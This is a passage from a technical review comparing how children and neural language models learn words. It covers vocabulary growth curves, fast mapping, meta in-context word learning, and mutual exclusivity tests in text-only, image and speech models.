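The baseline $\xi_i$ describes how efficiently the child learns at the reference age $a_0$ of 18 months, and the constant $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month. The important term is $\kappa$ (kappa). If $\kappa = 1$, each drop counts the same at every age, which Frank calls a pure accumulator. If $\kappa$ is above 1, later drops count more.

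The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance that a child says a word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. If $T$ is the age at which the odds are even, the two equations reduce to

$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

When age doubles, the odds therefore rise by a factor of $2^\kappa$, which is 2 for $\kappa = 1$ and 2,048 for $\kappa = 11$. A child with a 10% chance of saying a word at 12 months would have an 18% chance at 24 months if $\kappa = 1$, and a 99.6% chance if $\kappa = 11$.

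### How steeply children's vocabularies grow

Frank fitted this model to CDI checklists for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. The checklists came from five datasets in American English, Norwegian and Japanese. Every child had at least three checklists from different ages, because a single checklist isn't enough to tell whether a child learned efficiently from the start or sped up. The estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and in the fitted model 99.5% of children had a $\kappa$ above 1.

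He also tried simpler versions, in which all children shared one baseline or one $\kappa$, or $\kappa$ was fixed at 1. The full model fitted best in all five datasets. In a separate test on 371 Norwegian children, he fitted the model to a child's earlier checklists and predicted the next one, three months later. With five earlier checklists, a model with acceleration beat one without it for 92% of the children. Giving each child a separate $\kappa$ did not improve these predictions, so the data show strong acceleration on average but give little information about how much any one child speeds up.

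The pure accumulator fits these data poorly. It predicts that children learn the words on the checklist at ages ranging from 5 months to 254 months, or 21 years. Frank also estimated how often a child had heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. Within each class of words, children had heard the later-learned words far fewer times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

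### How steeply the models learn

Frank trained GPT-2 networks on English CHILDES transcripts, including the children's own speech. The full set had 24 million words, roughly what a child hears by age three. He built 18 selections from it, ranging from half a million words to all 24 million, and trained ten networks on each, which gave him rough counterparts to children of different ages.

He then fitted the S-shaped surprisal curve that Chang and Bergen use to 609 words from the checklist. For each word, the curve shows what share of the total fall in surprisal has occurred after a given amount of text. Its slope on a logarithmic scale has the same units as $\kappa$. The median slope was 1.16, and half of the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.46. Frank got similar values from checkpoints saved during a single training run, and from Chang and Bergen's four published models, which were trained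 on books and Wikipedia.

A second comparison looks at whole models. Researchers have found that a language model's loss $L$ falls with the amount of training text $D$ in a regular way:

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of text can remove. For Frank's models $\beta$ was about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the loss that could still be removed. This held from half a million words up to 24 million. The corresponding figure for children rose with age. However, Frank calculated the children's figure from their fitted $\kappa$ values, so it restates the steepness of their curves and is not separate evidence for it.

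### Are the two slopes the same quantity?

The slopes for children and models share a unit but measure different things. The model's slope tracks gradual progress in one learner, while the child's slope tracks the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, whether a parent ticks a box.

This difference alone could make children look steeper. Between 10% and 90% of learners knowing a word, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so

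$$\kappa = \frac{\ln 81}{\ln(t_{90}/t_{10})},$$

where $t_{10}$ and $t_{90}$ are the ages, or amounts of text, at those two points. Imagine a hundred copies of a model in which surprisal for "milk" falls gradually, with a slope of 1. Count a copy as knowing "milk" once it passes the halfway point. If ten copies pass by 4.5 million words and ninety by 5.5 million, the share of copies that know the word rises with a $\kappa$ of about 22. The same models would then look shallow on one measure and steeper than children on the other.

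Frank anticipated part of this objection. For each word, he took the share of children at each age who did not yet say it and fitted the same curve he had used for the models' surprisal.

| Learners | Number of children | $\kappa$, main analysis | $\kappa$, same curve as for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
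| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 on CHILDES | – | – | 1.16 |

The values for children fall to between 6 and 10, partly because pooling children who learn a word at different ages flattens the curve. Frank could fit only 135 of the 681 words in the Thal data this way. After he corrected for the flattening, the values were close to the originals, so the choice of curve did not create the gap between children and models. But the check still compares a share of children with a share of bits. For a closer match, researchers could give the models a pass-or-fail test, such as choosing between a real word and an invented one, and count how many copies pass after each amount of text.

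Researchers could also use a graded measure for children. Frank, Marchman and colleagues, in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, pooled eye-tracking data from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to six years. The children saw two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and heard the name of one. The share of time they spent looking at the right picture rose gradually, in proportion to the logarithm of age. The children mostly knew these words already, so the result shows that a child's grasp of a word keeps improving long after a parent would mark it as known on a vocabulary checklist. It is not a learning curve for new words.

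### Steep growth without bigger drops

Even if the children's slope is right, it may not mean that children learn more from each use of a word as they get older. Mollica and Piantadosi (2017), in *How Data Drive Early Word Learning*, fitted a different accumulator model to checklist data from 13 languages. In their model, a child learns a word after a certain number of informative uses, which arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and later uses count no more than earlier ones. They also estimate the age at which a child starts accumulating these uses.

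The waiting-time formula can be used to calculate how steep such learning would look to Frank. Mollica and Piantadosi give three made-up cases in which children learn a word at 24 months on average. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their formula.

| Collecting starts | Informative uses needed | One arrives every | 10% know the word at | 90% know the word at | Equivalent $\kappa$ |
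|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 4 | 6 months | 10 months | 40 months | 3 |
| Birth | 24 | month | 18 months | 30 months | 8 |
| 12 months | 12 | month | 20 months | 29 months | 12 |

None of these imaginary children gets better at learning, yet in one case their curve is as steep as that of the real children in Frank's data. The curve is steeper when a child needs to hear a word many times to learn it, because chance variation averages out. It is also steeper when learning starts late, because Frank counts age from birth. A child who starts accumulating experience at 12 months has twice as much at 24 months as at 18, but is only a third older.

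Estimates from real children also allow learning curves to be quite steep without acceleration. Mollica and Piantadosi found that children typically need about ten informative uses of a word, which occur about once every two months, and that they start accumulating these uses at around two months of age for words they understand. Those values correspond to a $\kappa$ of about 6. Accumulation starts later for words children say, which would make $\kappa$ higher. In most languages, their model predicted the second half of the learning curves from the first half better than two standard alternatives did.

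In Frank's formula, the odds that a child says a word depend only on $(t/T)^\kappa$. A high $\kappa$ could therefore mean that each exposure contributes more as children get older, or that every exposure contributes the same amount and a child who has accumulated enough of them almost certainly says the word. Checklists can't distinguish these readings, because they record only whether the child says the word, and both readings predict the same results. Frank's results do rule out a pure accumulator with a very loose link between exposure and learning, in which the age when 90% of children know a word is 81 times the age when 10% do.

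The fall in the number of exposures children need to learn a word looks like better evidence that they speed up, since it accounts for how often parents say each word, but it depends on which words are on the CDI checklist. The checklist contains words that many toddlers say, so a rare word usually gets onto it only if toddlers can learn it from few exposures. Frank found that $\kappa$ barely changed when he kept only the easier, harder or middling words. This suggests that the choice among the checklist's words matters little, but his analysis can't account for the rare, difficult words the checklist leaves out.

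Counting exposures may also be the wrong way to measure experience. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), adults watched 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with one word replaced by a beep or a nonsense word, and tried to guess the missing word. About 90% of the scenes gave them little help, and only 7% were highly informative. Mollica and Piantadosi found that a word's frequency was only weakly related to how often informative uses of it occur (correlation 0.32 for words children say). They suggest that a whole visit to the zoo might count as a single informative use of "tiger".

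To separate the two accounts, researchers could teach the same invented word to children of different ages, with the same number of exposures, and test them later. If the older children did better, that would suggest they learn more from each exposure.

### Why children might speed up

If children's vocabulary growth does accelerate, maturation is one likely reason. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) reviews experiments in which infants learn that kicking moves a mobile above the crib, or that pressing a button moves a toy train. Two-month-olds remembered this for one day, six-month-olds for two weeks and 18-month-olds for 13 weeks. An infant may forget one use of a word before hearing the next, but this would happen less often with age. Vocabulary growth would then accelerate even if children took in the same amount from each use of a word.

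Faster processing could also help children learn words. A child who quickly recognises "ball" in "can you put the ball in the crate?" has more time to work out what "crate" means. Frank, Marchman and colleagues found that children who recognised words faster at their first test had larger vocabularies and faster vocabulary growth afterwards. However, children whose recognition sped up more did not gain vocabulary faster, and the estimated link between the two kinds of growth was 0.00. They note that the data may have been too sparse to detect a link, and that their straight-line model may have missed one. The result counts against the idea that gains in processing speed drive the acceleration in vocabulary growth, and fits the idea that some children are better at both recognising and learning words.

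A third possibility is that children learn how to learn. They discover that names go with shapes, use the grammar of a sentence to guess at a new verb, and work out what a speaker must mean from what they already know. The toddlers who learned more names at home after Smith and colleagues trained them on shape-matched objects are a small-scale example. Frank also discusses a 2009 model by Mitchell and McMurray in which known words make new ones easier to learn. This help changed the shape and timing of vocabulary growth, but it could not create acceleration unless the spread of word difficulties already produced it. Mitchell and McMurray were studying the number of words known, not $\kappa$, so their result doesn't rule out learning to learn as a cause of Frank's high values, but it does show that this explanation needs a worked-out mechanism.

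Frank thinks the input is a less likely cause. In four sets of recordings, the number of adult words per hour hardly changed with the child's age, and parents do not usually tailor their speech closely to what the child can follow. Ordering CHILDES by the child's age did not help GPT-2 either. He leaves open whether conversations become richer in other ways, for example because a two-year-old can ask questions.

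Frank stresses two limits of his study. His evidence comes from how well a model fits, not from an experiment that changed children's experience. Parents' reports of what children say also reflect both vocabulary and the ability to speak, so better pronunciation could make word learning seem sudden and raise $\kappa$. He used these reports because they cover more ages and tend to be more reliable than reports of what children understand.

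Standard language models do not mature, so they have no counterpart to several of these changes. Frank doubts that ordinary training on a child-sized amount of text teaches a model to use what it knows to learn new words. He suggests that training a model specifically to learn new words might teach it this skill.

### Picking an object and remembering its name

In one of the best-known experiments on word learning, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett studied how few exposures a child needs. In 1978, they introduced a new colour word to three-year-olds in passing, by asking for an object with the words "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Wojcik reports that 7 to 10 days later, 8 of the 19 children picked the right object out of nine, when about two would have done so by guessing. After a ten-week break and two more exposures, 10 of the 19 succeeded. Psychologists came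 to use the term *fast mapping* for this ability to link a new word to a meaning after very brief experience.

Much of the later research tested children immediately, asking them only to pick out the object that a new word seemed to name. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, note that researchers had paid less attention to whether children can find that object again later. Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested both abilities in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*. Two-year-olds heard eight new names and chose among familiar and unfamiliar objects, and five minutes later the experimenters asked for the named objects again. The children had chosen very well at first but remembered very poorly. The result fits Samuelson and McMurray's warning that picking the right object is different from learning the word.

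Differences in how experimenters test memory explain some of the conflict with Carey and Bartlett. In many studies where children seemed to remember a word, the test asked them to pick the newly named object from a group of familiar ones. A child could do that by reaching for the least familiar object. Horst and Samuelson removed this shortcut by making all the choices in the test equally new to the child. Children in the same study could remember new words for five minutes if the experimenter named the object directly instead of leaving them to infer which object the word meant. *Where's the Advantage?* similarly found that mutual exclusivity helps children choose an object at first but does not help them remember the word later.

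Forgetting continues well beyond five minutes. In a study Wojcik describes, Vlach and Sandhofer directly named an object for three-year-olds and tested their memory after different delays. About 70% of the children recognised the word immediately, a little over 30% a week later and a little over 10% after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name several times and had the child say it, just over 60% still remembered it a month later. In another study, three-year-olds learned six new words, half taught with what the object could cause and half with other facts about it. Minutes after the lesson they did equally well on both, but 6 to 15 days later they understood only the words taught with causal information.

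Children can therefore work out a likely meaning from one use, but usually need more uses or a lot of help to remember it. This fits Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of about ten informative uses per word better than it fits the idea that children learn most words from a single use. For a test of "learning a word from a few examples" to be fair, researchers also have to specify whether the learner must remember the word afterwards.

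### Training a model to learn new words

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to learn new words from a few sentences, using a method they call Minnow. In each training episode, the model reads five sentences that all use the same word, with a placeholder in its place. If the word were "ski", the first two sentences might be "Susie learned to ___ last winter" and "People ___ on tall mountains". The model predicts each sentence from left to right, as in ordinary training, so it can predict the later sentences better by using what the earlier ones reveal about the missing word.

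The placeholder is the same for every word, so the model can't store the meaning of "ski" in its weights as the meaning of the placeholder. In the next episode, the placeholder may stand for "cellar". The model has to infer the meaning each time from the sentences it is given, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Training on many such tasks so that a learner gets better at new ones is called *meta-learning*.

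Wang and colleagues used only the speech to children in the North American part of CHILDES. For practice they chose 7,790 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occur between 5 and 200 times. They used each sentence for at most one of these words, so that no other episode would reveal what the placeholder stood for. Between practice batches, the model trained in the ordinary way on groups of unrelated sentences. The whole training set had 5.8 million tokens, about a third of them in the practice episodes. The model had 87 million parameters and trained on the whole set up to 30 times.

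The researchers tested the model on another 975 words that they had held back. For each question, they took four of these words and showed the model four sentences for each. They calculated the probability of a new sentence with one of the words after each set of four sentences, and counted the answer as correct if the probability was highest after the set with the same word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this model and for Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters and learned from far more text.

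| Test | Small model with Minnow | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B, new word deleted | Llama-3 8B with Minnow | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words, 4 sentences each | 72 | 71 | 58 | 79 | 25 |
| 8 words, 4 sentences each | 60 | 60 | 46 | 70 | 12.5 |
| 4 words, 9 sentences each | 75 | 77 | 67 | 85 | 25 |
| 8 words, 9 sentences each | 63 | 66 | 56 | 76 | 12.5 |

The small model did about as well as Llama-3 8B, though it was trained on roughly as many words as a child hears in a year. The researchers had removed the test words from its vocabulary, so it could not have learned them beforehand, whereas Llama's training data may well have included them, including in very similar sentences.

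A model can often find the right answer on this test by matching topics, because sentences about mountains and snow go together whatever word is missing from them. When Wang and colleagues deleted the new word from every sentence, Llama still got 58% right on the four-way choice, only 13 points lower than with the word in place. They report this check only for Llama, so it's unclear how much of the small model's 72% comes from learning words. Deleting the placeholder from the small model's test sentences would give a rough idea, though a model trained with a placeholder might do badly without one for other reasons.

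The tie with Llama also understates what Llama can do. In every question, the new word for Llama was an invented one, "dax". Wang and colleagues note that such words can carry associations. When they used "wug" in a related test, Llama sometimes defined it as a bird, as it is in a famous 1958 experiment on children's grammar. They then gave Llama the same kind of practice as the small model, but adjusted only its representations of the placeholder and of the mark between sentences. Its score rose from 71% to 79%, so much of the skill was already in Llama.

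In a second test, the model could not use topic as a clue. It saw one sentence for each of two new words from different word classes, such as a noun in "a ___ needs two people" and a verb in "she ___ at the group". It then had to decide which of the two words fitted new sentences on unrelated subjects. Guessing would give 50%. The small model scored 84.5% for nouns and verbs, 92% for verbs and adjectives, 54% for adjectives and adverbs, and only 38.5% for verbs and adverbs. Its average over the six pairs of classes was about 67%, compared with 64% for Llama before practice. The small model knew only about 2,200 words, so it saw many words in these test sentences as a generic "unknown word" mark. Wang and colleagues say this may have made the task easier.

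### What practice with new words can show

These results are good evidence that the speech parents address to children contains enough information for a general-purpose network, with no built-in rule about what words mean, to acquire some skill at using a new word after a few examples. Minnow is a strong counterexample to the claim that a learner needs billions of words, or innate constraints, to acquire any such skill. The evidence is limited to skill with text, since a model can find the right sentence for "ski" without ever having to identify a skier.

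Minnow's results are much weaker evidence about how children acquire the ability to learn words from a few examples, because the researchers designed the practice. They chose the words, collected uses of each one from different conversations, and put those uses side by side with a special symbol between them. Training then rewarded the model for using what the first sentences showed. A child hears the uses of "cellar" scattered over months, among thousands of other words, with nothing to mark it as a word to learn. Finding and connecting those uses may be most of the child's problem, and Minnow does this for the model before training begins.

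The model also never has to remember the new word. Its weights don't change during a test, so it retains nothing once the sentences are gone. It is even worse at keeping words than Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds, who chose well but forgot within five minutes. Minnow is therefore a model of the first half of fast mapping, working out what a word probably means, and explains little of the slow accumulation that the bucket models describe.

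Researchers could make the practice more natural by training a model on whole CHILDES conversations in their original order. They could also count how often a rare word comes up several times within a few minutes. If parents often repeat a new word in quick succession, ordinary training on these conversations might already provide episodes like those Wang and colleagues built by hand. The model could then take the same test.

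Nobody has measured $\kappa$ for a model with this kind of practice. Wang and colleagues trained on a single amount of CHILDES text, so they couldn't test whether the model needs fewer examples of each new word as it gains experience. Frank's series of models, trained on half a million to 24 million words, would suit that test well. If practice with new words produced a steeper curve than ordinary training on the same text, learning to learn would be a much more convincing explanation of why children's word learning speeds up.

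## Mutual exclusivity

One of the most consistent findings about word learning is that two-year-olds pick the right object for a new word, though they may have forgotten the word five minutes later. Researchers have looked for the same behavior in networks that learn only from transcripts and in networks that also receive objects as input, with conflicting results.

### What children do and why

In Markman and Wachtel's 1988 experiments, three-year-olds asked for "a dax" in front of a cup and a pair of tongs usually chose the tongs. When the only object present was one they could already name, they tended to resist a second name for it and took the new word to mean one of its parts or attributes, according to *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*. Matching new words with new things could explain why they chose the tongs, but not why they resisted a second name.

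The preference for the unnamed object appeared at 17 months in Halberda's experiment, though *The Role of Saliency in Learning First Words* cites signs of it at 10 months. The preference strengthens with experience. *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects* reports that four-year-olds rule out familiar objects more reliably than two-year-olds, and that children with larger vocabularies do so more reliably than others of the same age. Bilingual children, who hear two names for many things, generally show a weaker preference. But *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneată, Nortje and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether bilingual and monolingual children differ depends on age, vocabulary and the type of test.

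Markman's explanation is a constraint on the child's vocabulary, in which an object's existing name blocks a second one. Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues proposed a weaker principle, that new names go with kinds of thing that do not yet have a name, but it includes no rule against second names. *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* criticizes their theory for not specifying how a child acquires the principle. Attraction to novelty probably does not fully explain why children match new names to unfamiliar objects. In an experiment described in *One Function One Tool?*, children handled both the familiar and the unfamiliar object beforehand, to make them equally salient, and novelty alone could not account for the result.

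On the pragmatic account, which Diesendruck and Markson's experiment with facts supports, the child reasons that a speaker who meant the cup would have said "cup". Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, cite eye-tracking evidence from Halberda that adults and preschoolers reject the known objects before they settle on the new one. They also show how to write the reasoning as Bayesian inference. For a word $w$ and an object $o$ in view,

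$$P(o \mid w) \propto P(w \mid o)\,P(o),$$

where $P(w \mid o)$ is the chance that a speaker who means $o$ would say $w$. Suppose that a speaker who means the cup would say "dax" once in 1,000 times. The child knows no name for the tongs and treats 50 unknown words as equally likely names for them, so "dax" gets 1/50. If the two objects were equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{tongs} \mid \text{dax}) = \frac{1/50}{1/50 + 1/1000} \approx 0.95.$$

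In this calculation, the child chooses the tongs because "cup" has already used up nearly all the probability for the cup, and the calculation contains no rule about names. Another Bayesian account applies the inference to the whole vocabulary. Its learner prefers the simplest list of words and meanings that explains what people say, and a second name for the cup would make the list longer.

### Testing models that have no objects

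Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, looked for mutual exclusivity in models trained only on speech to children. After a pilot study, Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and tests, then trained 45 networks of the GPT-2 design on AO-CHILDES. The networks had 2.9, 8.9 or 33.5 million parameters and were trained for 5, 10 or 20 passes through the text, with five networks for each combination, each starting from different random weights.

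The main test used short passages about two familiar objects:

- Baseline: "there is a cup and a book. this is a ___"
- With a name: "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a ___"

Cacioli reasoned that a model with the bias would rule out the cup once the passage had named it, so the probability of "cup" in the blank should fall and that of "book" should rise. Cacioli tested ten pairs of nouns in both directions, which gave 100 results for every combination of size and training.

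Instead, naming the object tended to make its noun *more* likely. The table shows the percentage of results in which it did and the average rise in log-probability, expressed as a factor.

| Parameters | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 100% (3.1 times) | 100% (4.3 times) | 99% (4.4 times) |
| 8.9 million | 100% (4.3 times) | 100% (4.2 times) | 98% (2.2 times) |
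| 33.5 million | 100% (3.3 times) | 98% (2.9 times) | 85% (1.8 times) |

Psychologists call this *repetition priming*, in which a word that has just occurred becomes more likely to occur again. Further repetitions of "that is a cup" generally raised the advantage of "cup" over "book", though by the third repetition the gains were less regular in the networks with the most training.

Better models showed less priming. Cacioli measured quality by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely items. Perplexity on text held back from training ranged from 57.8 for the worst models to 15.2 for the best. Cacioli concludes that priming shrinks towards a level above zero and never turns into exclusivity, but the evidence that it would stay above zero is weak. A straight line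 fitted to the 45 results predicts some priming even at a perplexity of 1, but a logarithmic curve fits better and reaches zero at about 5.7. Cacioli argues, plausibly, that a model could get that low only by memorising the text. The trend is also uneven, since more training increased priming in the smallest networks.

### The control with invented words

A second test was more like the ones given to children. Cacioli added invented words to the models' vocabulary and gave them passages such as "there is a cup and a dax. the wug is the ___". An answer counted as consistent with mutual exclusivity if the model gave the invented word "wug" a higher probability than "cup". Cacioli then removed parts of the passage to see what the answers depended on. The scores are out of eight items, averaged over all 45 models, and chance is four.

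| Passage before "the wug is the ___" | Items consistent with mutual exclusivity |
|---|---|
| "there is a dax." | 6.0 |
| none | 3.1 |
| "there is a cup and a dax." | 2.7 |
| "there is a dax and a cup." | 2.3 |
| "there is a cup." | 0.7 |

The models did best when the passage contained no familiar object to rule out. In the full test, which included both objects, they did worse than chance. Mentioning an invented word made other invented words more likely, and mentioning "cup" made "cup" more likely. A researcher who had run only the version without the cup would have seen six successes out of eight and might have credited the model with an inference it could not have made. Running the test both with and without the familiar object takes little effort, and a similar check would suit many other prompt-based tests of reasoning about what a speaker means.

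These tests did not work on BabyBERTa, the small masked model. Its prediction for the blank changed by less than one part in a million whatever the earlier sentences were. It was trained on one sentence at a time, so it never learned to use earlier ones. This limit does not apply to masked models in general, which researchers could train on longer passages.

### What the transcripts teach

Cacioli attributes the priming to parents repeating themselves, as in "that's a ball. see the ball? can you get the ball?" In AO-CHILDES, nine nouns from the test, including "ball", "cup" and "dog", came up again within the next three sentences 36.4% of the time on average. Contrasts between objects were rare, since only 524 of the 893,989 sentences (0.06%) contained two of the nouns, and most of those were compound expressions.

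The second figure makes contrast look rarer than it is. Parents contrast many things besides these nine, and they can do it across two sentences, as in "that's a ball. this is a cup." The first figure is consistent with the direction of the effect, but the nouns that parents repeated most were not the ones with the most priming. The correlation was −0.15, though nine nouns are too few to settle the matter.

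Controlled rearing would test the explanation directly. If researchers shuffled the sentences of AO-CHILDES before training, nouns would no longer tend to recur in nearby sentences, and any remaining priming would have to come from the network's design or from repetition within sentences. Training the same networks on books or encyclopedia articles would also be useful. Those texts repeat their nouns too, so Cacioli's result may have little to do with the way people talk to children.

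### Does the test measure what children do?

The passages about the cup and the book contain no new word and no unnamed object, so nothing in them corresponds to the dax or the tongs. They also test a different rule. Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that each object has only one name, which still allows many objects to share a name, as all cups do. Even a child with a strong bias could naturally say "That is a cup. This is a cup" while unpacking a picnic. To expect "book" in the blank, one has to assume that "this" refers to the other object and that the speaker is naming the objects in turn. That is reasoning by elimination about a conversation, and Cacioli reports no answers from children or adults to show that people reason this way.

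The passages with invented words have a different problem. In the laboratory, the tongs are in view and nobody has named them. A text can't introduce an object without describing it, and Cacioli's passages introduce the new object as "a dax". The new object then has a name too, so under the rule of one name per object, "wug" can't refer to it either. The scoring doesn't correct for this, because it rewards the model for completing "the wug is the" with "wug".

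The invented words were also not quite new to the models. A word that never occurs in training has no useful list of numbers to represent it, so Cacioli gave each invented word the list of a randomly chosen rare noun, with a little noise added. This made "wug" nearly a copy of a noun the model had already learned. A model that reads single characters would avoid this problem, since it can represent any new word using letters it has learned.

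The experiment shows that networks of this kind, trained on this text, expect a recently mentioned noun to recur. That expectation would interfere with any inference by elimination from text. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the models lack mutual exclusivity. In a strict sense they can neither have it nor lack it, because it is a strategy for mapping words to objects. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024) notes that earlier computational studies all gave their models both words and objects for this reason.

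A text model can still have something similar to mutual exclusivity. The Bayesian calculation needs only the probability that a speaker would use a word for an object, and a description could stand in for the object. Researchers could compare the probability of "dax" after "there is a cup and a strange thing. people call the cup a" with its probability after the same text ending in "people call the strange thing a". If the model gives "cup" most of the probability in the first case, "dax" should be more likely in the second. As controls, researchers could remove the opening sentence, as Cacioli did, and repeat the test with familiar words that name neither object.

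### Why a network with objects can learn the opposite

Giving a network objects as well as words doesn't guarantee a mutual exclusivity bias. Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, paired 100 words one-to-one with 100 objects, representing each word and object only by a code. They trained networks on 90 pairs and then gave them one of the ten remaining words. The training did not show which object that word meant, but every training word had its own object, and ten objects still had no name. An ideal learner would divide all its probability among those ten, whereas an untrained network gives them about a tenth in total.

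Gandhi and Lake tried more than 400 networks, varying the design, the training method and the settings. By the end of training, almost all gave the ten unnamed objects close to zero probability. They had learned that a new word probably means something that already has a name, which is the reverse of mutual exclusivity. Even thousands of extra examples didn't help. One method, which penalised overconfidence, kept the probability of the unnamed objects at its untrained level, but it also made the network less sure of the words it had learned.

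The cause is the training rule, which language models also use. It raises the right answer's score and lowers all the others. The score of an object that is never named in training only goes down, so the network learns that words don't refer to that object. A child who learned this way would conclude that tongs have no name if she had never heard one.

The networks' bias was wrong for their data and would often be wrong for other data. Gandhi and Lake found that in collections of translated sentences, when a sentence contained a word that had not appeared earlier, its translation usually did too. For English and German, the chance of this stayed above 90% for about the first 4,000 sentences and above 50% for the first 37,000. A learner with little experience would therefore do well to expect new words to have new meanings.

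### Making words compete

Gandhi and Lake's networks made objects compete to be the meaning of a word. Gulordava and colleagues showed that the direction of the competition matters. They trained networks to turn words and objects into lists of 200 numbers, so that a word and its object end up with similar lists. In one version, training also pushed the word "book" away from wrong objects, such as a cat. In another it pushed the object, a book, away from wrong words, such as "kitty". The loss for this second version is

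$$L_w = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \cos(w, o) + \cos(w_i, o)\bigr),$$

where $\cos$ is the similarity of two lists, $w$ is the right word for the object $o$, and the $w_i$ are wrong words chosen at random. Training stops pushing once the right word is more similar to the object than the wrong one by a margin of 1. The third version used both kinds of competition.

The networks then chose an object for each new word, either by taking the object most similar to the word or by using the Bayesian rule to choose the object for which the word would be the most likely name. The first set of training data was 620 utterances from two CHILDES recordings, with notes on which objects were present. The second was photographs with descriptions. In this set, dogs were the new objects, and the networks never learned a word for them. The table gives the percentage of new words for which the network chose the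 new object.

| In training, competition among | CHILDES, most similar | CHILDES, Bayesian | Photographs, most similar | Photographs, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects for each word | 37 | 80 | 44 | 59 |
| Words for each object | 67 | 78 | 54 | 54 |
| Both | 87 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 45 | 45 |

When only objects competed, the networks did about as well as guessing, unless the Bayesian rule made words compete at the moment of choice. So the behaviour can come from how a learner stores words or from how it interprets a speaker, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Psychologists face the same ambiguity with children. With photographs, competition among words was not enough, because the networks also had to learn to tell the objects apart.

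Competition among words may help with learning in general. In *Calculating Probabilities Simplifies Word Learning*, Nematzadeh, Beekhuizen and colleagues trained a simpler statistical learner on 20,000 utterances to children, each paired with a coded scene. When the words in an utterance competed for each thing in the scene, the learned meanings had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones. The average was 0.83 both when the things competed for each word and when there was no competition.

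Gulordava and colleagues let the new words and objects appear in training as wrong answers, because an item that never occurs in training would keep the random list of numbers it started with. Vong and Lake (2022), in *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks*, object that the items were then no longer new. The network had already learned that "dax" doesn't mean cup, which is most of what the test measures.

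Vong and Lake therefore kept the new items out of the initial training. Their two networks learned ten names for unusual objects from pictures, then trained in the same way on one ambiguous scene with a new word, a new object and a familiar one. When tested on that scene afterwards, one network picked the new object over the familiar one 75% of the time, and the other chose each about equally often. The first network's result did not hold up when Vong and Lake varied the training settings.

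Two further experiments tested whether the networks use mutual exclusivity while they learn. In one, adults first learned that a word, say "toma", went with one object. They then repeatedly saw that object together with a new one while hearing "toma" and a new word. After three scenes, the adults had attached the new word to the new object. They began to accept the other pairings only after more scenes. One network attached the new word to both objects equally, and the other accepted every pairing from the start. In the second experiment, adults learned words better when a few of the other words were very common, presumably because they could rule out the objects whose names they knew. The networks did not benefit in this way. The networks reproduced the human results in four of seven experiments, and the three failures all involved mutual exclusivity.

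### Spoken words

A model that takes speech as input computes a representation of each word from its sound instead of looking up a stored one, so it can represent a word it has never encountered. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on recordings of 13 familiar words, such as "clock" and "elephant", paired with photographs of the things they name. They then tested it on 20 words that were not used in training, even as wrong answers. For each word, the model chose between a picture of a new object and a picture of a familiar one.

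The model chose the new object 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how much the network had learned about images and sounds beforehand, and 64% with a different training objective. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also tested other explanations for this result. Between two new objects, the model chose about evenly, so it had not already learned their names. Given a new word that matched neither picture, it still chose the new object 53% to 59% of the time. Given a familiar word, it chose the familiar object 70% to 87% of the time, so it did not just favor new pictures regardless of the word.

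Nortje and colleagues traced the preference to how the network arranges what it has learned. Training groups each familiar kind into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters far apart. New words and new pictures both fall between the clusters, so a new word tends to be closer to any new picture than to a familiar one. Nothing in the network prevents an object from having two names, so its behavior is closer to Golinkoff's principle than to Markman's constraint. Testing it with only a familiar object in view would distinguish the two.

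The model's preference is much weaker than the roughly 80% typical of three-year-olds, and it has odd exceptions. When it heard "bus" and had to choose between a bus and a boat, it chose the boat 91% of the time, probably because the two words begin alike. The preference was also strongest early in training and then declined, whereas in children it grows. But a child's vocabulary also grows, and this model never learned more than 13 words. Training models on 13, 50 and 200 words would allow a better comparison with children.

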